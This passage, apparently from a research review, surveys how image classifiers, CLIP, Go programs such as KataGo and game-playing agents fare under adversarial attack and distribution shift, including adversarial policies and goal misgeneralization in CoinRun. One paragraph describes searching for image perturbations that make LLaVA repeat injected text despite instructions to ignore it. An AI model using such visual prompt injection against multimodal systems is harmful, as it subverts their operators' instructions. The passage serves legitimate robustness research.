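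Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so the researchers studied a simplified version. They computed the best linear classifier for the clean data, used it to perturb the data once, and computed the best classifier for the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature gives no information about the label.

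Training with ℓ2-bounded perturbations generally did not help, and it did harm when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature. Training with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced data over a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, it helped only if the core feature was more separable.

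This may be because an ℓ∞ attacker reduces every feature by the same amount, which removes a larger share of a weak feature's signal. Suppose both features have a mean of 2, but the spurious one matches the label only 70% of the time, so its average agreement with the label is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. A perturbation of 0.2 then removes 10% of the core feature's signal and 25% of the spurious feature's, so the new classifier relies more on the core feature. If the spurious feature has the stronger signal, the same attack makes the classifier rely more on that feature instead, as Moayeri and colleagues found when they increased its scale.

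Standard adversarial training of a linear classifier gave results similar to those of the simplified version. But Wang, Pan and Wang ran their experiments on artificial data with only two features, because the separability of features in real photographs is hard to measure. The result helps explain the mixed record of ℓ∞ training, but nobody can yet use it to predict whether a given network will improve.

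### Cases in which training on attacks helps

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a training method that uses attacked images to improve ordinary accuracy. Many networks rescale the activity in each layer by its average and spread over the current batch of images. Attacked images have different averages from clean ones, so AdvProp keeps separate statistics for the two and uses only the clean statistics after training. EfficientNet-B7, a large network, gained 0.7 points on ImageNet, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet, and also did better on corrupted images. Training on attacked images can thus help with both synthetic and natural shift when the network can process them differently from clean ones. However, AdvProp is designed to improve recognition, and its results are not evidence of high robust accuracy.

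Adversarially trained features can also be a better starting point for new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and fitted them to other image collections. The adversarially trained networks often ended up more accurate than the ordinary ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. But this kind of transfer uses labelled examples from the new task, which a developer facing a distribution shift usually lacks. Features that transfer well can also depend more on spurious features, since the Waterbirds experiment also fitted a new last layer to adversarially trained features, and they did worse than ordinary ones on images with misleading backgrounds.

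### Attacks on models trained with broader data

CLIP is a good test of the opposite direction because its training data are far broader than ImageNet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, 2026) measured the accuracy of a large version of CLIP on 11 image collections. It averaged 76.4% on unaltered images, including 87.4% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255, half the usual size for ImageNet, its accuracy was 0.0% on every collection.

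Training on broad data gave CLIP good accuracy under natural shift but no measurable robustness to attack. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account that non-robust features remain useful for classifying new photographs, so training on a wider collection of photographs does not train a network to stop using them.

Adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked images, restored part of the lost accuracy. The same CLIP model then averaged 38.9% accuracy against attacks of size 2/255 and 23.0% against attacks of size 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 57.4%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 87.4% to 69.7%.

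Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested a smaller CLIP model on 14 collections, ten of which were also among those 11. Its accuracy averaged 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. Their best method, which fine-tunes on attacked web images and their captions, raised this to 37.74%. A rival method scored 37.93% under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

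They also measured accuracy on versions of ImageNet without any attack, which shows what the remedy for attacks did to robustness under natural shift:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.75% | 65.10% | 39.47% | 33.28% | 29.71% |
| Tuned on attacked ImageNet images | 61.74% | 59.94% | 36.91% | 21.47% | 12.32% |
| Tuned on attacked web images | 52.43% | 60.40% | 37.07% | 22.36% | 13.32% |

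The model tuned on ImageNet became slightly more accurate on ImageNet but lost more than a third of its accuracy on ObjectNet and more than half on ImageNet-A, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the drops. Any further training on ImageNet may undo some of the benefit of broad data, but the model tuned on web images lost almost as much. Determining how much of the loss is due to the attacks would require a model given the same further training on unattacked images.

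Combining broad data with adversarial training works better than using broad data alone. Xing and colleagues found that using more web images in adversarial fine-tuning steadily improved the results. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by connecting CLIP's image network to a language model. In one standard test, the original answered 0.0% of questions correctly under attack. A version with an adversarially fine-tuned image network answered 23.0%, and a version trained against attacks on web-scale data from the start answered 61.0%. Broad data contribute to robustness here because the model trained on attacked versions of them, as one would expect if robust learning needs more data.

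The benefit of giving a model more instructions or computation at test time also seems to depend on earlier training against attacks. McDonald and colleagues told versions of LLaVA to ignore any text inside an image, then searched for perturbations that would make them repeat such text. The instruction made the attack much harder against the most robust version but did not protect the original, against which the attack succeeded within 300 steps.

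Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA, which answers questions about images instead of classifying them. Replacing its image network with an adversarially tuned one reduced accuracy on questions about text in unaltered photographs from 45.3% to 25.2%, but raised it from 38.8% to 42.4% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Many of these photographs are blurred, so the gain may resemble the one that adversarial training brings on blurred CIFAR-10 images. But many VizWiz questions are also unanswerable, and a model that extracts less detail from images may score higher by answering "unanswerable" more often.

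### Reweighting and adaptation under attack

There is little direct evidence on whether group reweighting raises robust accuracy, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Reweighting makes the background uninformative about the label, but it leaves non-robust features that predict the label equally well in every group. In the tinted CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under attack was lowest when the tint was unrelated to the label, which is the condition reweighting tries to create. Retraining the last layer leaves the features from earlier layers unchanged, including those that an attacker can reverse.

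The two remedies can even cancel each other. This would happen if the training data contained both classifier A's weak features and classifier B's background. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 makes a learner rely on the background, which gives 95% robust accuracy. Reweighting makes it rely on the weak features, which work in every environment. A learner trained with both remedies can do no better than guess under attack, because no feature in the task is both core and robust. Real photographs presumably have features that are both, such as an object's overall shape, but a network has to learn them before either remedy can shift weight onto them.

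Test-time adaptation has a similar problem, because it uses the model's own confidence as a guide, and an attack can make a model confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues tested R-TPT, an adaptation method designed to resist attacks, under distribution shift. It scored 59.6% on natural shifts, slightly better than unadapted CLIP, but only 4.5% on corruptions, compared with CLIP's 25.5%. The attack-resistant design may not be the cause, since one method with a different purpose did even worse on corruptions.

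The table gives the effect of each remedy when a developer uses it alone:

| Remedy | Attacks | Corruptions | Natural shifts | Broken links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Large gain within the budget | Better in noise and most blur, worse in fog and at low contrast | Worse on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A | Usually worse with ℓ2 budgets, mixed with ℓ∞ |
| Randomized smoothing | Guarantee within a small radius | Probably like training on noise | No guarantee | No guarantee |
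| AdvProp | Not its aim | Better | Better on ImageNet-A | Little evidence |
| Broader data | Almost no gain | Large losses remain | Better | Better if the data include the rare combinations |
| Augmentation | No real gain from crops and flips | Better on most types | Depends on the alterations | Depends on the alterations |
| Reweighting, last-layer retraining | No gain expected | No gain expected | Better only if the shift changes the known groups | Better |
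| Test-time adaptation for CLIP | Little evidence | From 22 points worse to 5 better | From 2 points worse to 6 better | Little evidence |

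## Attacks and unfamiliar situations in game-playing programs

The evidence for the surface-statistics hypothesis comes from photographs, but a Go board has no texture, only 361 points that are each empty or hold a black or white stone. If Go programs also fail under attack, surface statistics cannot be the general explanation.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

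Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could only make legal moves, so the rules of Go took the place of a perturbation budget. It had "gray-box" access: it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. KataGo stayed fixed during training. The attacker started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search.

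The first attacker won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

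The attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness, which people can exploit too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against KataGo and four more leading programs.

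### The positions that KataGo misjudges

The attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in comments on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, and each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, it would have to add them up from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can go round and include the same liberties again, which makes the ring look safer than it is.

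Wu found that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Large rings that are open to capture probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play did little to train the network in a more complicated rule that handles them. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main cause of the weakness.

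### Three attempted defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from them, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

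Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In each case they tried both an attack that researchers already knew and an attacker trained against the defended program:

| Defence | Known attack wins | Newly trained attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions | 0% | 92%, and 56% in a test at 65,536 visits |
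| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. The new attacker in the table, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, then beat it at 512 visits. More search protected well against that attacker, but the attacker from the last round of training still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

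The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the convolutional design was to blame. A transformer can relate distant points on the board within a single layer, so it does not have to pass a count from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program to roughly the level of top human players, and it still lost to ring attacks. Wu's account of the counting error therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the scarcity of rings in self-play would affect a transformer too.

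*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But KataGo's defence also worked well against the original attacker, so results on recorded games are weak evidence of how a network would do against a new attacker.

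The KataGo project has since released its own transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger at analysing games. The most recent version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the current program would withstand a newly trained attacker.

KataGo also lost a match to the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). That loss is not evidence of the same weakness. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and won the second game by protecting that lead. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

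Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might uncover and remove such weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of methods of this kind in the fighting game Street Fighter. The methods generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of these players.

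### Agents that meet new levels

Game-playing agents can also fail without an opponent. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a simple video game, CoinRun, to measure this. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the right end. It sees only the pixels on the screen, and its only reward is for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on as many as they liked and test them on others. Their better network had these success rates:

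| Number of training levels | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on few levels learned solutions that did not work on others, and the number of levels they needed depended on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 68.1% of new mazes, and it took about 128,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training mazes and new ones. In both games, the same generator produced the training levels and the new ones, so these failures come from training on too small a sample, and training on more levels of the same kind is enough to fix them.

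Training on more levels does not help if they all share a misleading regularity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They also made the end wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

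The agent still gets many of the moved coins because they lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a more direct check, in which making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward.

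Here the coin is the core feature and the right-hand end is a spurious feature. The agent could rely on either during training because the coin was always at that end.

Varying the reward's position a little during training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But the amount of variety needed differs between games. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

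Developers can also make better use of the few informative levels they have. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent has learned to go to the corner, these tend to be the levels with the cheese elsewhere. When such levels made up 1% of those available, agents trained on a random selection still went to the wrong place, while agents trained on the adversary's selection learned to find the cheese. This resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses whole levels instead of small pixel changes. It can therefore help with a distribution shift that adversarial training on images does not cover, if the available levels include some examples of it.

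### What the opponent adds

The attack on KataGo works through a distribution shift. The attacker wins by leading the program into positions that self-play almost never produced, which the program misjudges whether or not anyone is attacking. When Wu set up ring positions by hand for three other Go programs, their networks also misjudged the positions badly. The attacker finds the error and repeatedly brings about a position that would otherwise occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

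An image attack limited to small changes works differently, because the altered picture stays very close to a familiar one. Wang and colleagues mention a closer equivalent in Go. Other researchers made KataGo play badly, when it had fewer than 50 visits, by adding two chosen moves to a position, although the added moves barely changed a deeper search's estimate of who was winning. Wang and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic, because an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win.

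The ring error can depend on a single stone that joins a chain of stones into a ring, and no local pattern shows whether the chain closes on the far side of the board. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that does not involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions were the same whichever version of that rule was in force. The version makes no difference in about 99.9% of positions.

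These errors fit the broader account of shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues, but not the surface-statistics hypothesis. KataGo and the CoinRun agent each seem to have learned a rule that worked well in training but failed in situations, rare or absent in training, where it differed from the correct rule.

Training with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels largely repaired the CoinRun agent, whereas KataGo remained open to new ring attacks after more than a year of training on ring positions. One reason is that a coin's position is easy to vary, while rings differ in size, liberties, the state of the group inside and many other features. Wu observes that what the network learns about one kind of ring carries over poorly to others. Part of the contrast also comes from the tests. Langosco and colleagues measured average performance with randomly placed coins, while Tseng and colleagues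 trained an opponent to find whatever weakness remained. A search for the worst possible CoinRun level might expose weaknesses in the repaired agent too.

Go differs from image classification in two ways. First, KataGo generates its own training data by playing against itself, so it rarely sees positions that it has no reason to create. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness is so widespread because the other programs that share it learned in a similar way. For the same reason, the failures of several Go programs are not independent evidence. Second, Go has no built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness, because a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so it cannot test the trade-off that classifiers A and B illustrate. One game is enough to show that a system can fail under attack without relying on surface statistics, but it provides no estimate of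 how often image classifiers or malware detectors fail for the same reason as KataGo.

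## Surveys of many models at once

KataGo's weakness is a single case, and most of the training experiments compared only a few networks. Several groups have tested hundreds or thousands of models at once. Their results are evidence about whether models that resist attack also tend to keep their accuracy under distribution shift.

### Effective robustness

A model that is better at its task tends to score higher on every test. Resistance to attack and resistance to shift can therefore look related across models merely because both rise with clean accuracy.

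Comparing models by their accuracy on shifted data is also misleading. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on photographs from a new source, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and call the first model more robust.

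They measure the difference with effective robustness, ρ:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(clean accuracy)

Here β(x) is the accuracy on shifted data expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. Suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy scored 69% on the new photographs, and those with 90% scored 83%. The first model in the example would then have an effective robustness of +6 points, and the second −7.

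To find β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. They then plotted the clean accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models against their accuracy on shifted data and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for practically all the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Changing a network's architecture moved it along the line but rarely above it. All the models did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but people are about equally accurate on both, so the drop is not simply due to the new photographs being harder to recognise.

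A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate. Suppose a training method lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 60% and accuracy on shifted data from 69% to 55%. If ordinary models with 60% clean accuracy score 47% on the shifted data, the new model has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points, even though it makes more errors on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

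### The survey of 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Besides ordinary models, they included 86 trained or designed for robustness, using methods such as adversarial training and augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data. The settings covered seven natural shifts, 38 types of corruption, restyled images, and PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

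They then checked whether models that did well on synthetic tests also had effective robustness under natural shift. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Single frames from ImageNet's video collection | 0.61 | 0.30 |
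| Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Resistance to attack barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and on ObjectNet it was associated with slightly worse results. Several models that performed very well on corrupted images had little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

The correlations are higher for video frames, perhaps because video is often blurred and compressed, like the corrupted images. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, and training with Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Neither method helped consistently on the other natural shifts.

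Larger and more varied training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2-like shifts, the best models with extra data had an effective robustness of one or two points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23, so a large amount of data was not enough by itself. At best, extra data reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. CLIP, released the following year, did much better on some other natural shifts because of its broader training data.

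Adversarial training helped on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than the network without this training. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 35.4% to 40.3% but lowered it on ObjectNet from 17.9% to 9.1%. A drawing keeps an object's shape but loses much of its fine texture, so learning to ignore fine detail helps a network with drawings but not with ObjectNet's odd backgrounds and viewpoints. But CLIP, whose training images from the web presumably include many drawings, lost accuracy on ImageNet-R when researchers fine-tuned it on attacks.

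### Consecutive video frames

The clearest gain from adversarial training came on a natural shift that resembles an attack. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. The test first measures a model's accuracy on one frame from each video. The shifted score counts the model as right only if it also classifies all 20 surrounding frames correctly. The frames are unmodified, but the score, like robust accuracy, depends on the worst case in a small neighbourhood.

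Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other, but they were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary models. Taori and colleagues could compare versions of ResNet-50 directly with the unaltered network. The effective robustness of these versions averaged 4.3 and 3.9 points on the two collections, while their accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points.

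The adversarially trained networks changed their answers less from frame to frame, but they misclassified more of the starting frames. On average, they added more errors at the start than they avoided afterwards. The robustness from adversarial training therefore carries over to natural shift when the changes are small and the score depends on the worst of them, as one would expect from the mathematics of the Wasserstein ball. Whether a developer should want it there depends on how much it reduces accuracy on clean images.

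One model, EfficientNet-L2, avoided this trade-off, combining high accuracy with effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two collections. It is a very large network that learned partly from its own labels for 300 million extra images.

### Tasks other than ImageNet

These results all come from ImageNet and related datasets. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, covered ten other image-recognition tasks, such as identifying animals in pictures from wildlife cameras. Each task has several datasets with the same labels. They fine-tuned networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, on one of a task's datasets and tested them on the others. This gave 172 pairs of training and test data and more than 31,000 networks.

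The straight line from ImageNet turned out to be one of four patterns:

- When networks learned from clip art and classified sketches, accuracy on the new data rose steadily with clean accuracy.
- When they learned from sketches and classified photographs, networks with almost the same clean accuracy differed widely on the new data.
- When they learned from infographics and classified quick drawings, nearly all of them failed, whatever their clean accuracy.
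- When they moved from one wildlife camera to another, there was no clear relation.

Wenzel and colleagues never found that models with higher clean accuracy were systematically less accurate on the new data, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases. Effective robustness is informative only where clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the new data well, so it suits ImageNet better than the wildlife camera images.

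Wenzel and colleagues also tested the networks against ℓ2 attacks of two sizes. Networks that were more accurate under attack were also more accurate on shifted data. To remove the influence of clean accuracy, the group predicted each network's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy. The attack results explained almost none of the remaining differences. Accuracy on corrupted images also lost most of its predictive value after this adjustment. The best predictor of a network's accuracy on one shifted dataset was its accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task.

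A separate analysis looked for a few underlying factors that could explain all the scores. Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images mostly reflected a single factor. Accuracy on naturally shifted data partly reflected a second factor, which hardly affected the other scores. A network's errors on attacked and corrupted images therefore seem to have more in common with each other than with its errors on data from a new source.

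The study compares networks with ordinary training or augmentation, none of which had adversarial training. It therefore shows that small differences in resistance to attack between such networks do little to predict how well they handle natural shift, but it does not test what happens when training greatly increases that resistance. The nine architectures also had different earlier training, in some cases on different data, which may explain some of the differences between them.

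### Robust accuracy on shifted data

An attacker may also alter an input that already comes from an unfamiliar source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested defences against this combination. They attacked 706 models, all trained to resist attacks, using images from 23 distribution shifts (15 corruptions and eight natural shifts). AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many tests, so they used an attack that was about 32 times as fast and gave similar results.

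Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. The drop varied greatly by type of shift. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, it was 30 points for fog and 32 for low contrast, but only 9 for Gaussian noise.

In *OODRobustBench*, distribution shift lowered the robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model from 70.7% to 44.4%, and that of a much weaker model from 43.3% to 25.3%. The paper describes this as diminishing returns, because better models lose more points. The best model still kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%, and still led by 19 points, down from 27.

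Across models, robust accuracy before a shift predicted robust accuracy after it well, and the relationship was again linear. Some models were far off the line, including one that lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss. By extending the trend, the researchers predicted that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. A few variants of adversarial training lifted models above the trend, but extra data, augmentation and larger models had little or no such effect.

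Models also did badly when the type of attack changed. The researchers tried six attacks that the models had not trained against, including larger budgets, a different norm, recolouring and slight bending of the image. Average losses ranged from 18 to 42 points, with the largest for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks. Robustness to norm-bounded attacks poorly predicted robustness to recolouring or bending, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that few real attackers are limited to small pixel budgets.

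Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust models on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Some robustness carried over, including robustness with a mathematical guarantee. The amount depended little on how similar the new images looked to the training images, so a developer cannot safely judge it by eye. They also found that, in a medical application, training on attacked images improved robustness on unseen data with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

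### Training data, model size and the meaning of "attack"

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so it is hard to tell whether size or data helps. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects by testing 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after someone alters them.

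Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training images went with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in the number of parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But the two sizes had a correlation of 0.59 across the 36 models. Fitting both together gave

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

The largest training set was about 18,000 times the size of the smallest. Over that range, the formula based on data alone predicts an improvement of 13 points, while the joint formula predicts only 2. How carefully the data was prepared seems to matter more than its amount. DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

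Two of the study's six kinds of attack cover the image with semi-transparent geometric patterns, one adds other objects, and one randomly changes colour, contrast or brightness. The other two are the ImageNet-C corruptions and the renditions in ImageNet-R. None of the six involves searching for a given model's weaknesses. Most are what other researchers call corruptions, and ImageNet-R is a natural shift, so the formulas mainly describe distribution shift.

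Zimmerli and colleagues list the lack of gradient-based attacks as a limitation and suggest testing whether the trends hold under such attacks. The trend for data almost certainly does not hold with ordinary training, since CLIP had no measurable robustness to white-box attacks despite its broad training data. Larger models seem to be more robust when the training is adversarial. Among the adversarially trained ConvNeXt networks that Liu and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 54.3% for the small version to 60.1% for the large one.

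Clean accuracy may also explain part of the effect of model size. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers under shifts that gradually grew stronger, and larger models again lost less accuracy. The number of parameters no longer explained this advantage after an adjustment for clean accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues counted only images that a model had first classified correctly, which removes some of this confounding. But a more accurate model may also have classified those images by a wider margin, and the formulas don't account for that.

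The group also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks could then handle new shapes and rotated patterns, but not new colours. Six people classified images under the most damaging pattern with more than 93% accuracy even at its highest opacity, so the pictures were still recognisable.

### Shared origins and the choice of shifts

The models in a survey are not independent. Many of the 204 ImageNet models are variations on ResNet-50, and most learned from the same photographs, so a pattern across them may be specific to ImageNet and a few popular designs. But comparing models with different training data is unfair in another way, because ImageNet accuracy is a natural baseline only for models trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) recommends predicting accuracy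 under distribution shift from several ordinary test sets, which usually works better than using ImageNet alone.

A correlation between two scores does not mean that improving one will improve the other. Taori and colleagues found that models which coped well with brightened or blurred images tended to have more effective robustness under some natural shifts. But models trained on such images had no substantial effective robustness on those shifts, so something else must have produced the correlation. Only experiments that change the training and hold the rest constant can establish a cause. In such experiments, adversarial training has helped with some shifts and done harm with others.

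A survey's results can depend on which shifts it includes. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight more there. This abrupt change occurs because the dataset's makers selected photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and nothing similar appears on ImageNetV2. The strength of a shift can also affect the results: *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger.

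Test sets also become outdated. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that web-scale training data already contain blur and JPEG compression, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for models trained on such data. High scores may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. LAION-C's six new distortions, designed to be unfamiliar even to these models, proved difficult for recent systems, including Gemini and GPT-4o.

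All of these surveys concern images. The definition of effective robustness applies to any task with labelled data from two sources, but malware detectors or language classifiers may not follow the same lines, since many image tasks do not.

Results can also correlate usefully across images even when they correlate only weakly across models. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 classifiers on pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then rephotographed. For each classifier, the study took the original images that it had labelled correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct label on synthetically corrupted copies, treating the lowest probability as the highest risk. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth of the images contained 67% of the failures on screen pictures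 and 45% of those on prints. When the images were ranked by the classifier's confidence in the unaltered image instead, the riskiest fifth contained 58% and 36%. Under the most extreme print conditions, the corruption ranking was hardly better than chance. The image-by-image records had mixed benefits at the level of whole models, where the other surveys make their comparisons.

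## A decade of attempts to fix each failure

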